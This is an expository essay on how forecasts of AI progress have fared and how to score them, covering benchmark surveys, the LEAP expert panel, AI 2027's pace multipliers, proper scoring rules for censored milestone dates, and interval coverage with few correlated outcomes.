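The median forecast had a lower loss than a forecast of "no change" on all five, by 79% on average. Part of this reduction comes from an out-of-date starting point. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. If "no change" starts from that score, the reduction on that benchmark is 23% instead of 73%.

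The near-perfect FrontierMath median was also partly luck, because earlier and later forecasts erred in opposite directions and their errors almost exactly cancelled. o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before this was announced was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

The worst miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suggests this was because some people didn't extrapolate the existing trend and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, given the scrutiny those scores would attract. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected the score to climb to around 90%, where flawed problems might stop it, but it stalled at 81%. On RE-Bench, a few people forecast scores above 1.82,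 which the survey's notes implied was the maximum.

The crowd did worse on questions outside the benchmarks. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion, almost twice the median forecast of $16 billion. About 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, compared with a median forecast of 2%. The share had been about 0.4% a year earlier, so the no-change rule would have been much more accurate than the crowd.

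The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The cybersecurity and biological risk forecasts, scored in the first section, had squared errors of 0.16 and 0.49. A third rating, for model autonomy, also rose. The median forecast had given that a 65% chance, for a squared error of 0.12. The Brier score over the three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, so the question about that rating had no answer.

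Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast of a quantity, and a little over a third of them gave a valid one.

| Question | Valid 80% intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

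For the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, as did 65% of those for the other two questions. The overall figure is 77%, close to 80%.

This measure differs from coverage in energy forecasting, where one team's intervals are compared with thousands of outcomes. Here, the 906 intervals were compared with only seven outcomes. More than 100 people's intervals were compared with the same outcome, so they tended to succeed or fail together. If AI companies' revenue had been $16 billion, most of the revenue intervals would have contained it without any change to the forecasts. The OSWorld figure is also uncertain because Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, and it isn't clear which result the share refers to.

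Forecasters' long-term views didn't predict their accuracy. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions likewise had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

### Quantile forecasts from a panel of experts

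The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI forecasts. The time-horizon question at the start of the first section comes from it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It sends out five or six questions roughly once a month, pays experts $2,000 a year, and gives prizes for accuracy.

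The LEAP panel gives probabilities for events and, for most quantities, quantiles at levels 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. These quantiles are enough to calculate a pinball loss or a weighted interval score for every person on every such question, but they give only one central interval, the 50% interval. Because progress has been so fast, levels that LEAP doesn't collect, such as 0.90 and 0.95, would be among the most informative.

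A scorer also has to decide what counts as the panel's forecast. For the share of American working hours that will involve generative AI in 2030, the median expert's three quantiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. The institute also pools all the experts' distributions into one, whose middle half runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The pooled interval is wider because it includes both the disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues warn that pooling calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one, so the pooled interval's coverage wouldn't show whether the experts were calibrated.

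The first clear miss was on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the 2026 question would resolve at 33% or more. Because the best score can't go down, the median expert's pinball loss at level 0.5 on that question will be at least 9.5, half of the 19-point error.

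A commenter on the institute's post points out that the set contained only 15 problems. The best models before GPT-5.2 had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was a bad miss, but each problem was worth almost 7 percentage points.

The miss on FrontierMath was larger. In LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of experts had a median of 90% or more. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the best score was already 94% by September 2026. The final result will therefore be between 94% and 100%, so the experts' median will have a loss of 9.5 to 12.5 points and the public's a loss of 22 to 25.

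Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and joined the panel in August 2025, made the same mistake. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. He now thinks he gave too little weight to how benchmark scores grow, because a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, so the odds of solving a problem rose about 34-fold, from 0.020 to 0.686. Another 34-fold rise in 2026 would bring the odds to about 23, or a score of 96%, by the end of the year. Extrapolating the odds this way would have done far better than the LEAP panel, and it is a version of the trend rule that beat individuals in the 2022 tournament. But this comparison benefits from hindsight. The panel answered in mid-2025, without the year-end score, and extending the trend in percentage points instead would have given a forecast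 of 79%.

### The spring 2026 time-horizon forecasts

The time-horizon forecasts from April and May 2026 can't be scored until the end of the year, but they already look low. Before the survey closed, the Mythos preview had reached an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, close to the experts' median forecast of 3.4. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every seven months from then on, the long-run pace METR found for the 50% horizon, it would reach nearly 7 hours by the end of December. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

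LEAP also repeated a question from its first survey, which asked people to rate how important a technology AI will be in 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, nine months apart, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Forecasters who make full use of what they know should revise upwards about as much as downwards in the long run, because their forecasts should already include any change they could foresee. One upward revision is consistent with that, but a long series would suggest, well before 2040, that the early forecasts had been too low.

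The Forecasting Research Institute has not included accuracy scores in its reports on the later surveys. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on the survey of May and June 2026, gives new forecasts and compares only one of them with events. The median expert had given a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

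### Who came closest?

Todd thinks that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "in six months" as six to 18 months. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

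Todd's ranking is a reasonable summary of his examples, but it is not a score. The groups didn't all answer the same questions, and company leaders rarely give probabilities for their predictions. A leader who says "by next year" could mean a 50% chance or a 90% chance, and the two would result in very different losses.

He also doesn't state the probability his own intervals were meant to cover. He counts five forecasts of quantities, of which three were inside his interval and two were far too low. LEAP asks for the 25% and 75% quantiles, so if he used those, they are 50% intervals, and three hits out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster would get. For 90% intervals, three out of five would be a poor result. Two of the three hits, on time horizon and revenue, are for the end of 2026, so they could still become misses.

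### The Millennium Prize question

The largest errors were about mathematical research. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve one of the others or substantially help to solve it. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

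In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The LEAP question is about solving a problem, not validating the solution, so on its plain wording the answer is yes for all three dates, and the squared errors are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027, a squared error of 0.86. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

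The experts also disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability of 30% or less, and a quarter gave 81% or more. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a problem within "a year or year and a half". The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes. That timing was only a couple of months too early, although the solution came from OpenAI.

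Many forecasters who gave low probabilities relied on the base rate, one solution in 25 years. A constant rate of 4% a year implies about a 9% chance of a solution by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, which almost exactly match the median expert's forecasts. The base rate reflects how often people had solved such problems without AI, so it was a poor guide once AI could do research mathematics.

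Others had a better argument for low probabilities. The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, and the only award so far took more than seven. If the question required an award, a solution published in September 2026 couldn't count before September 2028. The 2027 outcome would then be no, and the same 10% forecast would have a squared error of 0.01 instead of 0.81. A forecaster who reasoned from the prize rules could have been right about the mathematics and still given a very low probability.

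### Measuring pace instead of accuracy

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in a July 2026 update.

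They give each prediction a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario and 0.5 if it is half as fast. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. If pace means actual progress divided by predicted progress, the multiplier is 2.5/13, or 0.19. For OpenAI's value, a ratio of times is more natural. The company was worth $300 billion in April 2025, and in the scenario companies reach $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached it in October, so two months of predicted progress took about six, which gives a multiplier of 0.33. Its revenue of about $20 billion, however, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

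The overall figure depends on how the multipliers are combined. Averages over categories of prediction range from 58% to 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer these to the mean of 75% and median of 84% over individual predictions. The multiplier for METR's 80% time horizon is 1.04 against a central run of their April 2025 model, but 0.66 against the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

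A pace multiplier is useful for revising a timeline. The scenario's final year runs from 1.75 to 2.75 years after April 2025. Dividing both numbers by a multiplier of 0.65 moves that period to between late 2027 and mid-2029, the range Lifland and Kokotajlo give before adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff. A multiplier of 0.75 gives mid-2027 to the end of 2028.

However, it is not a proper score. Making it proper would require a penalty, most obviously the distance from 1. If a forecaster believes a benchmark has a 60% chance of rising by 10 points and a 40% chance of rising by 30, the median of that forecast is 10 points.

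| Reported rise | Expected distance of the multiplier from 1 | Expected pinball loss at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.4 × (30/10 − 1) = 0.80 | 0.4 × 20/2 = 4 |
| 30 points | 0.6 × (1 − 10/30) = 0.40 | 0.6 × 20/2 = 6 |

Pinball loss rewards the forecaster for reporting 10, the honest median. Scoring by distance from 1 rewards reporting 30, which the forecaster considers less likely. If a score can't fall, a prediction that is too high is never more than 1 away from the target, but one that is too low can be off by any amount. Forecasters scored by distance from 1 would therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

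Averaging the multipliers before measuring the distance from 1 creates another problem, because errors can cancel. A scenario with multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 would average exactly 1, a perfect score.

A multiplier also doesn't reflect how sure the forecasters were. *AI 2027* describes a single course of events. Todd says its writers thought this course the most likely, but their median was later, so they roughly expected a slower pace than the scenario's. Scoring their beliefs would require the probabilities they gave to faster and slower courses. Even so, Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and on pace alone, it was closer than most of the LEAP medians were on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro.

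### Who reports coverage or a quantile score?

Among the AI forecasting records described so far, only the AI Digest survey has coverage figures for stated intervals, which Epoch AI reported in an appendix. None has a pinball loss or CRPS. The institute's summary of the 2022 tournament gives accuracy in standard deviations and the probabilities of four results. LEAP collects quantiles that could be scored this way, but its reports give medians and ranges without scores. Todd counts hits without stating a coverage level, and *AI 2027* has no intervals.

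In an older review of its own AI questions, Metaculus used methods closer to those of energy forecasters. It scored forecasts with the Brier score for yes-or-no questions and CRPS for quantities, and compared both with naive baselines. The crowd's forecasts beat the baselines on both kinds of question, and did better on quantities. The yes-or-no forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, which is 17% below the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. Metaculus cited this score to dispute critics' description of those forecasts as "near chance".

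Most current effort goes into scoring forecasts made by AI, on subjects that have little to do with AI milestones. The best-known example is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of conflicts, share prices and economic statistics. Its main measure is the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Epoch AI describes 100% on this scale as perfect, 50% as an uninformed guess, and 0% as wrong as possible. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the change of scale in March 2026 did not change the rankings, and the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

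The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The comparison uses superforecasts from 2024, adjusted for the difference in questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters and ForecastBench's first quantile questions for that autumn, but there is no sign yet that it has added the quantile questions.

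## How can a forecast date be scored before the milestone arrives?

An energy competition can score every forecast within days, but a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone may remain unresolved for decades. If no model has achieved 80% success on 8-hour tasks by the end of 2029, someone scoring the spring 2026 survey then will know only that the milestone date is later than 2029, a limitation statisticians call censoring.

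### Why scoring only the milestones that have arrived fails

The obvious solution is to score each milestone when it arrives and ignore the rest. This favours forecasters who expected early dates.

Suppose a forecaster's quantiles for a milestone at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 1, 4 and 12 years from now, and the scoring date is 3 years away. If probability is spread evenly between neighbouring quantiles, the forecaster gives the milestone a 37% chance of arriving by the scoring date. If the forecast is scored only when the milestone arrives by then, the other 63% has no effect on the score. The best median to report is then the median of the arrival dates within the first 3 years, which is about 1.6 years. The forecaster's actual median, 4 years, would be at least a year too late in every scored case.

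Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, explain that if a scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by reweighting their own distribution in the same way before reporting it. Counting only arrivals gives them a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same incentive for disasters. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed a way to emphasize some outcomes without creating this incentive.

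*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) measured the effect in a simulation. The simulation generated lifetimes for 10,000 products, each the sum of three random parts, with an average of six months. Three forecasters knew the first two parts and had to forecast the third, which averaged one month. One used the correct distribution, one assumed an average of half a month, and one assumed an average of three months. A fourth forecaster knew only the first part but used the correct distribution for the rest. The table gives their average CRPS in months, where lower is better.

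| Products and period counted | Correct | Too early | Too late | Correct but less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products, whole lifetime | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 | 0.949 |
| Only products that failed within 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 | 0.841 |
| All products, first 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 | 0.440 |
| All products, first 12 months | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 | 0.920 |

About 21% of the products failed within 4 months. Among those, the forecaster who always predicted failure too early scored better than the one with the correct distribution. The last two rows show scores after a correction, which ranks the correct forecaster first again.

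### Clipping the forecast and the outcome

Pinball loss can score a forecast date before the milestone arrives if every date after the scoring date, in both the forecast and the outcome, is first replaced with the scoring date. Let H be the time from the forecast to the scoring date, q the quantile forecast at level τ, and t the time when the milestone arrives.

q* = min(q, H) and t* = min(t, H)

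As usual, the weight on the gap between q* and t* is τ if t* is later than q* and 1 − τ if it is earlier. The scorer can always calculate t*, because a pending milestone has t* = H. In the example, H is 3, so clipping turns the quantiles 1, 4 and 12 into 1, 3 and 3.

| Level | Still pending after 3 years | Arrived at year 2 | Arrived at year 2, without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
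| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Suppose a second forecaster gives quantiles of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years. If the milestone arrives at year 2, this forecaster's total is 0.45, better than the first forecaster's 0.7. If the milestone is still pending, the second forecaster's total is 1.45 and the first's is 0.2. If those were the only two possible results, the second forecaster would have the better expected score only if the probability of arrival were above 83%. A rule that ignored pending milestones would never have penalized the second forecaster for being too early.

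Clipping keeps pinball loss proper because it never reverses the order of two dates, though it can make them equal. Before the scoring date, the slope of the expected loss is F(q) − τ, as it is without clipping. For the median in the example, F reaches only 0.37 by year 3, which is below τ = 0.5, so the expected loss falls until year 3 and is flat afterwards. Every answer of 3 years or more, including the true median of 4, therefore minimizes the expected loss. Taggart and colleagues prove that clipping keeps the loss proper for every quantile, and for prediction intervals whose ends are quantiles.

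Clipping only the outcome would penalize a forecast that may still turn out to be right. With a pending milestone recorded as "3 years", the unclipped 90% quantile of 12 years would incur a pinball loss of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

### CRPS up to the scoring date

Averaging the clipped pinball loss over all levels and doubling it gives the threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫ (F(x) − 1{t ≤ x})² dx, for x from 0 to H

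This is the ordinary CRPS, except that the integral stops at the scoring date. Gneiting and Ranjan multiply the squared difference at each threshold x by a weight, which here is 1 up to the scoring date and 0 afterwards. Allen and colleagues prove that any such weighting gives the same score as stretching or squeezing the scale for both forecast and outcome, then calculating the ordinary CRPS. For this weight, the change of scale is the clipping described above.

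Each threshold is a deadline, and on any scoring date we know whether the milestone arrived by each deadline that has passed. The score therefore builds up over time, and later events never change the part already counted. In the earlier example, with yearly deadlines from 2027 to 2031 and a milestone that arrived at the end of 2029, the forecast's score is 0.01 years at the end of 2028, 0.17 at the end of 2029, 0.26 at the end of 2030 and 0.27 at the end of 2031, which is the full CRPS.

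The loss for a single quantile builds up in the same way. If the quantile's date passes before the milestone arrives, the loss then grows by τ per year until the milestone arrives. If the milestone arrives first, the loss grows by 1 − τ per year until the quantile's date. In the example, the loss for the 90% quantile of 12 years grows by 0.1 a year from year 2, reaching 0.1 by year 3 and 1.0 by year 12.

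Hydrologists score forecasts this way when most events don't occur within the forecast period. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast when an Australian river would first pass a flood level at eight locations. Both systems forecast 168 hours ahead, and in more than 81% of the 665 forecast runs the river didn't reach even the minor flood level in that time. The average scores for minor floods were 3.29 and 3.74 hours, a statistically significant difference. For major floods they were 0.001 and 0.009 hours, presumably because both systems almost always correctly forecast no major flood.

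### Forecasts that differ only after the scoring date

A drawback of clipping is that it gives the same score to two forecasts that differ only after the scoring date. After 3 years, for example, a forecast with quantiles of 1, 4 and 12 years scores the same as one with quantiles of 1, 40 and 120 years, whether or not the milestone has arrived. Similarly, at the end of 2029, the experts' median of 2030 for the 8-hour milestone and the public's median of 2037 will have identical losses, so any difference between the two groups' scores will come from their lower quantiles.

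No scoring formula can recover information about what happens after the observation period ends. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that distributions that agree up to that point predict exactly the same data. A scorer who has watched for two years can't test a five-year probability without assuming something about how the first two years relate to the next three.

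The choice of scoring date can also change the ranking of imperfect forecasters. In the simulation, the well-informed forecaster who was always too late beat the less informed one over the first 6 months (0.380 against 0.440), but lost over 12 months (0.943 against 0.920). Contest organisers should therefore fix the scoring date before they see any results.

Average dates are worse still, because no scoring rule applied before the milestone arrives can reliably reward forecasters for reporting their true averages. Suppose one forecaster gives even odds to year 1 and year 4, for an average of 2.5 years, and another gives even odds to year 1 and year 4.8, for an average of 2.9. If they are scored after 3 years, both expect a 50% chance that the milestone arrived in year 1 and a 50% chance that it has not arrived yet, so no penalty can lead one to report 2.5 and the other 2.9. Taggart and colleagues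 prove this in general. A survey that will be scored before every milestone has arrived should ask for medians and other quantiles instead of an average or "expected" year.

### The censored log score

The log score also has a version for pending milestones. With f as the forecast's probability density, the penalty is

−ln f(t) if the milestone arrived by the scoring date

−ln(1 − F(H)) if it is still pending

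In the example, the forecaster gave a 63% chance that the milestone would still be pending after 3 years, so the penalty if it is still pending is −ln 0.63 = 0.46. If the milestone arrives at year 2, where the forecast density is 0.133 per year, the penalty is −ln 0.133 = 2.0. A forecaster who gave only a 1% chance of arrival, spread evenly over the 3 years, would get a penalty of 0.01 if the milestone is still pending and 5.7 if it has arrived. As with the ordinary log score, the penalty has no upper limit, whereas the clipped CRPS cannot exceed 3 years.

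For a pending milestone, the censored log score depends only on the total probability of arrival by the scoring date. One forecaster might put 37% on the first week and another might put 37% on the last week before the scoring date. Both receive a log score of 0.46, but the clipped CRPS is about 0.40 years for the first forecaster and almost zero for the second. The CRPS penalises the first forecaster more because they gave a 37% chance of arrival by each deadline over nearly three years, and the milestone missed them all.

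De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, show that the same method of censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome, then applying the score, works for any strictly proper score. They also prove that a test based on the censored log score is the most powerful for choosing between two given distributions on the part of the scale that matters. This power is useful when only a few milestones have been resolved. With quantile forecasts, however, the scorer would first have to choose a curve to fit through the quantiles to get a density.

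Another option is to score only milestones that have arrived, comparing each arrival date with the forecast's distribution of dates given arrival by the scoring date. Allen and colleagues describe proper scores of this kind. But a forecaster who gave arrival a 1% chance and one who gave it 99% would get the same score if they spread those probabilities over the period in the same proportions.

### Which survival scores are improper?

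Medical statisticians have scored forecasts with censored outcomes for decades, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. But several of their popular scores are improper, meaning that a false distribution can score better than the true one. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives examples.

| Score | True distribution | False distribution |
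|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent concordance (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.749 |
| Survival-CRPS (lower is better) | 3.884 | 1.646 |
| Brier score at one date (lower is better) | 0.220 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Brier score (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Concordance measures how often the forecasts put two patients in the right order, so badly calibrated probabilities can score well on it. The true distribution had the best censored log score in every example.

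The survival-CRPS is the easiest of these to mistake for the clipped CRPS. It uses the full CRPS if the event has happened, and otherwise stops the integral at the censoring date, which here is the fixed scoring date. Placing probability after that date, rather than on it, increases the penalty if the milestone arrives in time and makes no difference if it doesn't. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by moving all of that later probability to the scoring date, which means claiming that the milestone is certain to arrive by then. The clipped CRPS avoids this by stopping the integral at the scoring date in both cases.

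The two Brier scores in the table have a different fault. In a medical study, patients leave at different times, so the scorer gives more weight to the remaining patients to make up for those who left. If some kinds of patients tend to leave earlier and the weights don't account for it, the score becomes improper. When all milestones are scored on one fixed date, none drops out early, so the ordinary Brier score works for every deadline up to that date.

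Pinball loss also becomes harder to use when cases end at different times. One established method splits each censored case into two parts, one at the censoring date and one far in the future. Yanagisawa (2023) proved in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* that the resulting score is proper if the split is correct, but the correct split depends on the unknown true distribution. Using the forecast's own probabilities to set the split is risky. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, a log score adjusted this way ranked the true distribution second in three of four settings, and a version of CRPS ranked it last in one.

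AI forecasts would face the same difficulty if a benchmark's owners stopped testing new models before the scoring date. The usual corrections assume that when testing ends is unrelated to when the milestone would have arrived. This would probably be false because owners tend to retire a benchmark when models are close to the top score. It is safer to commit to a scoring date and keep testing until then.

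### Milestones that may never happen

A forecaster who thinks a milestone may never arrive can give "never" as an upper quantile. If the milestone did arrive, ordinary pinball loss for that quantile would be infinite. Clipping replaces "never" with the scoring date, which keeps the loss finite.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about such a milestone in the spring 2026 survey. Respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning a commercially available system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labour. They also gave the year they would expect this agreement if it happened.

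A scorer has to combine the two answers before clipping. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, even odds that it comes by 2050. The forecast probability of agreement by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall median is the later year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%. In 2040, the conditional year could be scored by itself only if agreement had already come, which would again favour early dates.

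### Coverage when some intervals are still open

Coverage has a similar problem. In the running example, the 80% interval is 1 to 12 years. After 3 years, there is a 10% chance that the milestone arrived before the interval began, a 27% chance that it arrived within the interval, and a 63% chance that it has not arrived, which leaves the result open. Across many such intervals, counting only the settled ones would give 73% coverage, counting the open ones as hits would give 90%, and counting them as misses would give 27%. An interval from 5 to 15 years is worse, because any result settled in the first 3 years must be a miss.

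*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted instead of by what happened. For dates, this means counting only the intervals whose upper end has passed. By then, it is known whether the milestone arrived within each interval. Because the outcomes didn't affect which intervals were selected, a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should still contain 80% of the outcomes. In the example, however, the scorer would have to wait 12 years.

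Checking one quantile at a time gives results sooner. Once the date of a forecast's 10% quantile has passed, we know whether the milestone arrived by then. Over many milestones, about 10% should have arrived by their 10% dates. In the example, the 10% quantile can be checked after one year and the median after four. These early checks can show whether forecasters expect milestones too soon, but they provide little evidence about calibration at the upper quantiles.

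With enough data, forecasters can use clipped dates to correct their calibration. Taggart and colleagues did this for forecasts of when the wind in Botany Bay, Sydney, would first exceed 15 knots during an 18-hour period. They used data from 2023 to convert each single forecast time into a 50% interval, and recorded "not within 18 hours" as 1,000 hours, though any number above 18 would have given the same score. On data from 2024, the average clipped interval score fell from 6.02 to 2.66 hours, partly because a range had replaced a single time. They had a forecast for every day of the year to learn from, and the wind had passed 15 knots on 73% of days in 2023.

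### Forecasts that change over time

Forecasters often change their minds before a milestone arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that one large survey's median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, when the survey was repeated a year later.

A forecast date can move later simply because time has passed without the milestone arriving. If the milestone in the running example hasn't arrived after one year, the forecaster should drop the 10% that was on that year and scale up the rest. The median then moves from year 4 to year 5, so it is still four years away. A forecaster who keeps postponing a date may therefore have been calibrated from the start. If the median moves earlier while the milestone is pending, the forecaster must have revised it for some reason other than the passage of time.

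If only the latest version of a forecast were scored, someone could postpone every quantile by a day, every day, and lose almost nothing until the milestone arrived. Each version needs its own score, over a period set in advance. The flood forecasters do this by starting a new 168-hour period with every run. An AI survey could ask the same question every January and score each answer three years later. Comparing the old and new versions on the same scoring date would also show whether the revisions had helped. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's importance in 2040, 15% of those who had answered before raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

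If forecasters can revise at any time, the scorer can score the forecast in force on each day and add up the results. Dividing the total by the number of days the question was open looks harmless, but it makes the score improper. Suppose a milestone will arrive either after exactly one year or not within the four years of the contest, with equal probability. During the first year, forecasters give the probability that it will arrive within the four years, and the scorer uses the Brier score. If the milestone arrives, each day of that first year counts for 1/365 of the average. If it doesn't, each day counts for only a quarter as much. The best report p minimises

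0.5 × (1 − p)² + 0.5 × ¼ × p²

which gives p = 80%, although the forecaster believes 50%. Dividing by the full four years in both cases, with no loss after the milestone arrives, makes 50% the best report again.

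## How much can a few related outcomes show?

A proper score favours the best forecaster on average, but over a handful of outcomes, someone else can easily come first. How much to trust a result depends on how many outcomes there were and how closely they were related.

Coverage is the simplest case. If n outcomes are independent and each interval has probability c of containing its outcome, the standard error of the observed coverage, which is its typical distance from c, is

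√[c(1 − c)/n]

If outcomes are independent, the standard error of the observed coverage of 90% intervals is 0.3 percentage points over the 8,760 hours of a year and 13 points over five questions. With five questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses at least two outcomes about 8% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes has a 53% chance of missing at most one, and so of appearing calibrated. To have an 80% chance of detecting that forecaster while accepting a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a calibrated one, a scorer needs about 25 independent outcomes, or about 80 if the true coverage is 80%.

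### When 20 questions are worth two

These figures assume that one miss makes another no more likely. If every pair of outcomes has correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. The effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5, 20 questions give about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

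The right value of r depends on what the scorer is averaging. Suppose the errors of the median forecasts are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. If the scorer averages these errors to see whether forecasters tend to be too low, the 20 questions are equivalent to the 1.9 independent outcomes calculated above. If the scorer measures the coverage of 90% intervals, the average is over hits and misses, which have a correlation of only about 0.16. The 20 questions are then equivalent to about five independent outcomes, so the standard error is again 13 points.

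The four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute reported from its 2022 tournament were all higher than forecasters expected. For a calibrated forecaster with independent errors, the chance of all four results landing above the median forecast is 1 in 16. If the errors are correlated at 0.5, the chance rises to 1 in 5, so four high results would not be surprising.

### Why benchmarks move together

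A new model often sets records on several benchmarks at once. OpenAI's o3, for example, raised the best scores on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified while the AI Digest survey was open. Anyone who hadn't expected a model that strong gave forecasts that were too low on both benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, measured how closely benchmark scores are related. They collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which is 23% of the possible pairs. They hid some scores and tried to predict them from the rest. The predictions were best when the method described each model by two numbers. On benchmarks that the same models shared, two such factors explained more than 90% of the variation. The typical error on a hidden score was 4.6 percentage points. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last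 Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) were enough to predict the rest of its scores to within about 4 points.

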